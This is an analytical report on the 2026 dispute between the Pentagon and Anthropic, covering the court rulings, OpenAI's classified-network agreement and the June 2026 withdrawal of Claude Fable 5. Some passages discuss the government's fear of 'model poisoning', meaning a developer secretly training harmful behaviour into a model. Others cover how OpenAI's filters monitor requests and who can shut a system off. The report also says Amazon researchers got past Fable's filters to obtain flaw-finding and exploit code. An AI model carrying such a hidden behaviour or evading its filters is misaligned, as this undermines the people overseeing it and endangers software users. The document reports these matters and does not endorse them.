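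The two sides could honestly describe this conversation differently. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, since without exceptions the prohibitions would have been absolute. But a commander might have heard that a company executive would decide, perhaps within minutes, whether an operation could go ahead. Michael had a fair point, because with a written rule the commander at least knows in advance what the contract allows, while an exception granted by phone depends on the judgement of whoever answers. Anthropic was in effect asking to keep residual control over two uses.

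The phrase "approval role" still overstated the power Anthropic would have had. Anthropic could not see or stop a violation, so Claude would have answered the same prompts whether or not anyone had called the company for approval. The military would have risked breaching its contract by not calling, but Anthropic could not have interrupted an operation.

Michael also objected to a remark about a military operation, which an Anthropic executive he did not name had made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for supporting operations. Michael took the remark as questioning whether the military should have used Claude in the operation, a use he thought the existing contract plainly allowed. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive. It may have been the legality or ethics of the operation, or whether Claude was capable of the task. Michael did not identify anything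 Anthropic did to stop the use, and before the designation Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

The division of control probably made this misunderstanding more likely. Anthropic had no logs to consult, so asking a contractor was one of its few ways to find out how the military was using its model. The Pentagon then heard about the question second-hand, during a tense negotiation and active military operations.

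### The deadline of 27 February

By then the argument had also become public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, even in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended and described the meeting to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in an account the government did not dispute. She said Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities, called the company's concerns understandable and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. But he said the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic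 did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

He also said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin thought this threat undermined the designation, because the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. The two positions could both be true, since a military that depends on a supplier has more to fear if that supplier is untrustworthy, but it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the software.

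Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the military makes military decisions but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department.

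Some civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day, and the General Services Administration suspended it on the service other agencies use to access AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's services while it looked for replacements, and Hegseth's announcement required the company to keep providing them for up to six months.

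The formal justification came after Hegseth's announcement. Michael's memo was ready one business day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Anthropic received notices under two laws. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

They did not reach an agreement. Also on 4 March, the news site The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei had accused the Pentagon and his rival OpenAI of lying about their new agreement. The government later cited this memo in court as a reason for distrust, but nothing suggests that officials had seen it when Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March.

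### Each side's best argument

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the limits on military action would depend on which company had won which contract, and a commander might discover a limit during combat. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over uses that the law allows.

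Anthropic's best argument is that a use can be lawful and still be beyond what its product can safely do. An aircraft maker sets limits on speed and load without claiming a say over the air force's missions. A developer that has watched its model fail in testing has good reason not to sell it for tasks where the same failure could kill the wrong people. The argument is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic was partly objecting to what the law permits. But refusing doesn't take away the government's right to decide, because the government can use a different model or build one.

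Elected officials should decide what the military may lawfully do, but that doesn't mean every company has to sell them the means. Anthropic had offered to leave, and Judge Lin said repeatedly that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. There would have been much less to argue about in court if the Pentagon had only ended its agreements with the company, because the lawsuits were about the additional measures, above all the formal finding that Anthropic was dangerous.

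The Pentagon had one practical reason to do more than cancel Anthropic's contract. A contractor could still bring Claude into the Pentagon's systems as part of a product, with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Lin replied that Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already appear to provide ways to exclude subcontractors.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

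Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, as Lawfare explained in its live notes on one of the hearings. Judge Lin heard the case about section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed after lawmakers became worried in 2010 that foreign-made technology could leave the military open to attack. She temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders on 26 March, and issued a final ruling on 27 August.

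Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin read this as covering secret acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

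The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter it during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. In a declaration on 17 March, he still thought it reasonably likely that the company's leaders would change the model or shut it off. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not reach a deployed model, he discussed only the risk from new versions in his next declaration. By the summer, the government was telling the court that its true concern was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train harmful behaviour into a future model, rather than real-time access.

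Poisoning is at least possible, because a developer controls what goes into training, and a customer who tests a model with a limited number of prompts might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The new theory also better explains the six-month transition, since the Pentagon could safely keep using a version it had already tested while refusing new ones. But the government had searched the existing software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left its distrust of the company as the only thing that set Anthropic apart from other developers.

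Judge Lin then asked where the distrust came from. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. If it did, the government had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

Much of her evidence came from the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk increased when the company began dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a supply-chain risk, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

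The government argued that Anthropic's refusal would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Its best evidence is probably the ultimatum of 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, in which Hegseth gave Anthropic the chance to avoid the designation by accepting a contract term. Judge Lin answered that the government now claimed to fear tampering whatever the contract's terms, so accepting the term would not have prevented the designation. That doesn't quite follow, because an official can believe that some risk would remain without believing that he would have acted on it.

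Her argument about the breadth of the orders was stronger. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's applied to private business unconnected with the military. Concern about the integrity of military software doesn't explain why either order was so broad. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on commercial dealings, but he never withdrew it.

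The breadth also affected which legal test applied. The government has more freedom to penalise its contractors' speech when it acts as a customer, for example by ending a contract. Judge Lin decided that it had instead used its governing power, making a public example of one company to influence others, and that it would have lost even under the more lenient test for customers.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. It gave Anthropic no warning and no chance to correct the memo's errors about how Claude works, which violated the company's right to due process. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given his office this responsibility, but nobody had changed the regulation. Hegseth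 had to tell Congress which less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Judge Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. Her decision also let the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

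### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It concerned the designation under section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend that designation while the case was pending. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The court agreed to hear the case quickly but had not yet decided whether the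 designation was lawful.

At the May hearing, two of the judges focused on how hard it is to predict what an AI model will do. Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September they formed the majority that upheld the designation, and Katsas wrote the opinion.

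The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by section 4713, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The result differs from Judge Lin's partly because the two laws are worded differently. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority therefore did not have to find Anthropic hostile or say that Judge Lin had misread the other law.

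It did have to decide what "manipulate" means. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to quotations from the opinion in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, although the word suggests trickery in everyday English and comes at the end of a list in this law that begins with sabotage. On the majority's reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's training influences which requests Claude will carry out, which could constrain a military operation. The majority concluded that such training can count as manipulation even if the company means no harm and can't access the model after delivery.

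This reasoning applies even if Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, a point Judge Lin had stressed and one that had damaged the government's case in California. Trained restrictions are part of the weights and keep working without any help from the developer. For a soldier whose request Claude refuses, it makes little difference whether the refusal comes from a remote command or from training six months earlier.

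The evidence that unexpected refusals were a problem for the Pentagon looks weaker. The two prohibitions that caused the dispute were contract terms. The only refusals Judge Lin's order describes were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. The government may act on a prediction before anything goes wrong, particularly in war. But any model can refuse unexpectedly, including the ones the Pentagon is buying to replace Claude, so this danger alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon designated only Anthropic.

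The majority's reading could also apply to many other companies. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and most software makers decide what their products will and won't do. But to designate a company, the Pentagon must also show that less drastic measures are unavailable, which the majority accepted it had done in this case.

| Question | Judge Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
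|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| What conduct counts? | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also training that could constrain the military's use, whatever the motive |
| Could the Pentagon have done something less drastic? | It gave no sign of having considered this | No, and it had shown this well enough |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No, because a response from Anthropic would not have changed the decision |
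| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The wording of the two laws explains the first two rows, but not the disagreement about the Pentagon's motives, since both courts had the same underlying facts and record, according to Mondaq. Some of that disagreement may come from the courts reviewing different actions. Judge Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are the clearest signs of a wish to punish. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower order excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

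Even so, the majority went further than it needed to in finding that this order had no connection to Anthropic's public advocacy. The Pentagon drew its reasons largely from Michael's memo, which lists the company's conduct in the press as one factor that raised the risk. The majority could more plausibly have held that the refusal was enough to explain the designation. In April the same court had traced Hegseth's determination to a refusal by Anthropic, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

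The majority's view that the missing notice was harmless is also hard to reconcile with a recent decision by the same court. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company" without proper notice. As Judge Lin pointed out, the court said it could not presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. Anthropic had a stronger claim than most to that chance, because it could have corrected Michael's belief that the company could switch Claude off. But explaining the technology might not have changed the defence secretary's mind, because his real objection was to the contract terms.

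Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, four months earlier, she had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision. Anthropic cited her dissent when it asked the court to reconsider.

### What the rulings allow and what may change

For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain under section 4713. Judge Lin's order still blocks the designation under section 3252 and stops the agencies she ruled against from carrying out Trump's ban. Civilian departments can therefore buy Claude, but military offices have orders to remove it. Mondaq gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its work with Anthropic.

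Contractors are in a less certain position. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, reports that during the California case the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for civilian customers, or as a general tool for writing software for the Pentagon. This was far narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Under section 4713, a contractor has to remove Claude only after a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing. But the Pentagon had already asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and a company that depends on military work may well drop Claude before anyone orders it to.

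On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign actors, that Hegseth bypassed the notice the law requires, that the majority overlooked direct evidence of retaliation, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process.

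By October, employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations had already filed briefs supporting Anthropic. That month, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full court to take the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

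*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court. That is hard to accept when the majority's definition of manipulation could cover almost any software supplier. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, and appeals courts turn down most such requests. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote.

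## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and the demand for any lawful use

The term Anthropic refused was part of a policy for every company that sells AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted the term on 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, but said it could still prevent the uses that worried Anthropic because it would run the software that checks requests to the model and the model's answers.

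### Hegseth's order of January 2026

The "any lawful use" policy takes up a few lines of a six-page memorandum on AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It isn't clear whether the under secretary met the deadline. The template wording the Pentagon issued in October covers a different requirement, that models be truthful and politically neutral, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*.

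Under an any-lawful-use term, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. A court could overrule them, but only if someone found out about the classified use and had the right to sue over it.

Hegseth also wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for testing, which had taken months for an earlier OpenAI product, even for unclassified work. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned models don't quite do what people intend. Frequent updates also make the Pentagon more dependent on the developers. To make developers easier to replace, Hegseth told programme managers to buy systems whose parts an outside company can swap without the main contractor's help.

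### A similar clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through. On 6 March it proposed a clause for AI purchases that would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted, as Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains. The clause would have overridden all other contract terms on AI, including the seller's terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

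The law firm Jenner & Block points out that the draft also barred a system from refusing to answer because of its supplier's discretionary policies. This went further than the language Hegseth had ordered. A developer would have had to change its model's trained refusals and filters as well as give up its usage policy.

Suppliers objected that they could not keep such promises. Baker Botts, another law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model obeyed every provision, even though it bought access on standard online terms it could not negotiate. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, argued in *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that the clause should cover only AI that makes decisions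 or directly produces what the agency is paying for, and objected to a ban on foreign AI components.

GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June it published a much narrower version, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarises. Under this version, the government may use a model only for the work the contract describes, and only with its commercially available features. It drops the ban on refusals, and suppliers keep ownership of their models and need not disclose the weights. It also sets separate duties for the developer, the model's host, the integrator and the company that delivers the finished product, all of which the March draft treated as "service providers".

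Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA has apparently not issued a final clause since. In October, GSA agreed to a 40% discount on Claude for government bodies (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026).

### What OpenAI says it kept

In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which is based on contract papers the government released. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, covers its work on classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

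The next day OpenAI published extracts from the contract with its own explanation. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as assigning citizens social credit scores. OpenAI said four things would protect these red lines.

- The model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI does not install it on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone.
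- OpenAI runs the "safety stack", its name for the model's safeguards. These include classifiers, which are filters that sort requests or answers into allowed and forbidden kinds. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over them.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
- The contract restricts surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons.

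OpenAI's post does not name the cloud provider or explain how the safeguards work on a closed network, where OpenAI can't run its filters over the internet as it normally would. Presumably, either its cleared staff work inside the network or the cloud provider operates the filters for it. In either case, OpenAI would need the Pentagon's permission to read prompts and install updates, and the Pentagon could withdraw that permission.

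The engineers' role is also partly unclear. The February amendment allows them to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, and help officials set up and use the system. They could learn a lot there about how the military uses the model. But "in the loop" can mean anything from advising on a project to approving each use, and OpenAI has not published any term that lets its staff stop a particular use.

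### The wording on weapons and surveillance

Under the contract's main permission, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The limits that follow are narrower than OpenAI's red lines.

OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but its contract rules out "independently" directing them only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Democratic senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a person to approve each strike. The contract's published wording also provides for AI in autonomous systems, by requiring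 tests before anyone deploys it.

OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but the restriction on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. They cite the surveillance laws by the year Congress passed them, which doesn't show that later amendments are excluded. Other parts of the contract may settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

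OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model on board, which the cloud-only rule prevents. The rule is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but it would not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to weapons over a working link. To prevent that use, OpenAI would have to rely on its filters, its staff and the contract.

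The original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may legally buy large amounts of personal data from brokers. Analysing that data with AI could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

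The amendment is a substantial improvement because it restricts a practice that the law allows. It still leaves room for dispute over surveillance that the Pentagon calls incidental, such as collecting Americans' messages while monitoring a foreigner. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but that promise does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published.

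### Who decides when a filter blocks a lawful request?

Suppose an officer asks the model to rank people in a foreign city by how likely they are to be fighters. The Pentagon's lawyers consider the request lawful, but OpenAI's classifier blocks it. The officer gets no answer, so OpenAI controls the outcome for the moment.

The Pentagon could then complain that it had paid for a system it may use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon has a right to use the system as built, including its safeguards, but no guarantee of an answer to every question. Both readings fit the published extracts. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safeguards but doesn't quote a clause that grants it. The released version of the February amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that might resolve the question, but the government blacked out all of it.

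OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the filter let a request through and the company thought the use violated the contract. It has not published how much notice it would have to give, or who would decide whether the use was a violation. The Pentagon controls the network, the clearances and the payments, so it would probably have the stronger position in a long dispute. It had also just tried to exclude one of OpenAI's competitors from military work for refusing a contract term.

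A more basic limit of the filters is that a classifier can recognise a request to track a named person but may not be able to determine from the prompt whether that person is an American, where the data came from or whether a judge approved the search. OpenAI says its system will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but to do that reliably, its staff would need to know about the operation as well as the prompts.

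OpenAI could also loosen the safeguards itself. It says it will not deploy a model without them, but full discretion would allow it to remove one filter or make another more permissive. None of the published terms requires it to keep any particular safeguard. If it dropped the filters, the model's trained refusals and the contract's prohibitions would remain, but OpenAI would lose its best means of catching violations.

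The Pentagon has wanted AI models that refuse fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number as the first document. OpenAI says the first document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer told The Intercept that it was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the term, but by OpenAI's account the Pentagon proposed it.

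### Anthropic's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. He cited mass surveillance with commercial data as an example of a gap in the law.

OpenAI replied that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It said other developers had reduced their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It did not think Anthropic should be designated a supply-chain risk, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

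Amodei was right about commercial data, and OpenAI in effect conceded this when it amended the agreement on 2 March. OpenAI was right that Anthropic had little means of enforcement. Anthropic's prohibitions were clearer, but it had no way to check whether they were followed. OpenAI accepted weaker prohibitions and says it can check compliance. Outsiders can compare the wording but can't test OpenAI's filters, so the "80%" figure is a guess.

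The Pentagon's choice looks odd if it mainly feared that a company would interfere in operations. A filter that OpenAI runs could block a request during a battle, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. The Pentagon may have cared more that OpenAI accepted the principle that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, or it may have expected the filters to block very little.

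### Running the model or handing it over

The table compares OpenAI's arrangement, as OpenAI describes it, with a model that runs without its developer, as Claude Gov did.

| Kind of control | OpenAI's model in the cloud | A model handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | OpenAI and presumably the cloud provider | The customer or its host has a working copy |
| Approving or replacing a version | OpenAI supplies updates; the Pentagon's approval process is not public | The customer can keep an old version for as long as it likes |
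| Granting user access | Presumably the Pentagon | The customer |
| Seeing prompts and logs | OpenAI says it can check for violations; how much it sees is not public | The customer only |
| Setting permitted uses | The contract, with OpenAI's filters on top | The contract, with whatever refusals the developer trained in |
| Shutting the system off | The Pentagon, and perhaps OpenAI | The customer |

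OpenAI's design lets the company notice misuse and fix faults that the customer might not understand. It also allows a faulty filter, a business dispute or a mistake at OpenAI to interrupt military work. A government that runs its own copy of the model avoids most of that risk, but the people who know the model best may never find out if it starts giving bad answers in secret work.

The goals in Hegseth's memorandum favour different designs. A closely involved developer makes it easier for the Pentagon to get new models every few weeks, but the Pentagon can more easily avoid suppliers' limits if it has its own copy of a model. Open models offer more of that freedom because their developers publish the weights. If the licence allowed it, the Pentagon could retrain an open model to refuse less without asking anyone.

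### The agreements of May 2026

In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection. OpenAI said its part was the agreement it had already announced. SpaceX now includes Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which had agreed in February to supply its model Grok for classified systems. Nvidia and Reflection both work on open models, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that both were new to classified work. Reflection had not publicly released a model by the time of Warren's letter in July.

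The Pentagon said only that the agreements allow "lawful operational use", and gave no prices when Noury asked. At least one of the other companies may have negotiated its own terms, although The Decoder assumed that they had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. A person familiar with one company's agreement told reporters, without naming the company, that the agreement calls for respect for constitutional rights and for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

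The day before the announcement, Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's limits were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to Financial Express's *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. That position is hard to reconcile with a requirement for human oversight, which is also a supplier's condition on how the military fights unless it only repeats existing Pentagon policy.

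The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that their agreements lack one, because the government had not yet released the companies' contracts for classified networks. Warren asked Hegseth to say by 20 July whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording that it denied to Anthropic.

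The change may be small for the cloud providers. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and it wasn't clear in May whether the new agreements altered that work. The Pentagon also hasn't said whether a cloud provider that hosts another company's model must enforce the developer's limits.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Claude to other models, according to Vincent. That included all the work on Maven, the military's main targeting and intelligence software, where Palantir is the integrator. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it.

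## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its networks, other parts of the US government were working with Anthropic to decide who should get its newest model. In April 2026 the company introduced Claude Mythos, which can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. Two months later the Commerce Department used export law to restrict the model's successors, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer.

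### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to organisations that could use it to fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the first group was 12 US technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

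Later in the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, and the administration approved it. Officials therefore had a say over who could use the model, through negotiation rather than a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and "relevant national security agencies" among the bodies the company worked with that spring, but doesn't say which of them used Mythos.

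The trouble began when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company the administration suspected of links to China. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

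### From launch to shutdown in four days

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Taking part was voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that passed dangerous requests to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same model without those filters, released to a small group that already had access to the first Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of Fable's release several times and that the government had not objected.

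The launch also changed who could see customers' prompts. Until then, Bedrock, Amazon's service for businesses to use models from many developers, had kept prompts away from those developers. To use Fable there, customers had to let Amazon's cloud business, AWS, send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. Anthropic kept this data for 30 days and its staff could review it, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic wanted the data to catch people trying to get around the filters. AWS described this inconsistently. It told customers in a product notice that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure" (AWS, 2026), but warned in its longer launch post that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary".

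Amazon's researchers, who were meanwhile testing Fable's filters, found a way to make the model identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was selling Fable to its own customers, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown, though it isn't clear that Jassy expected one.

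The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

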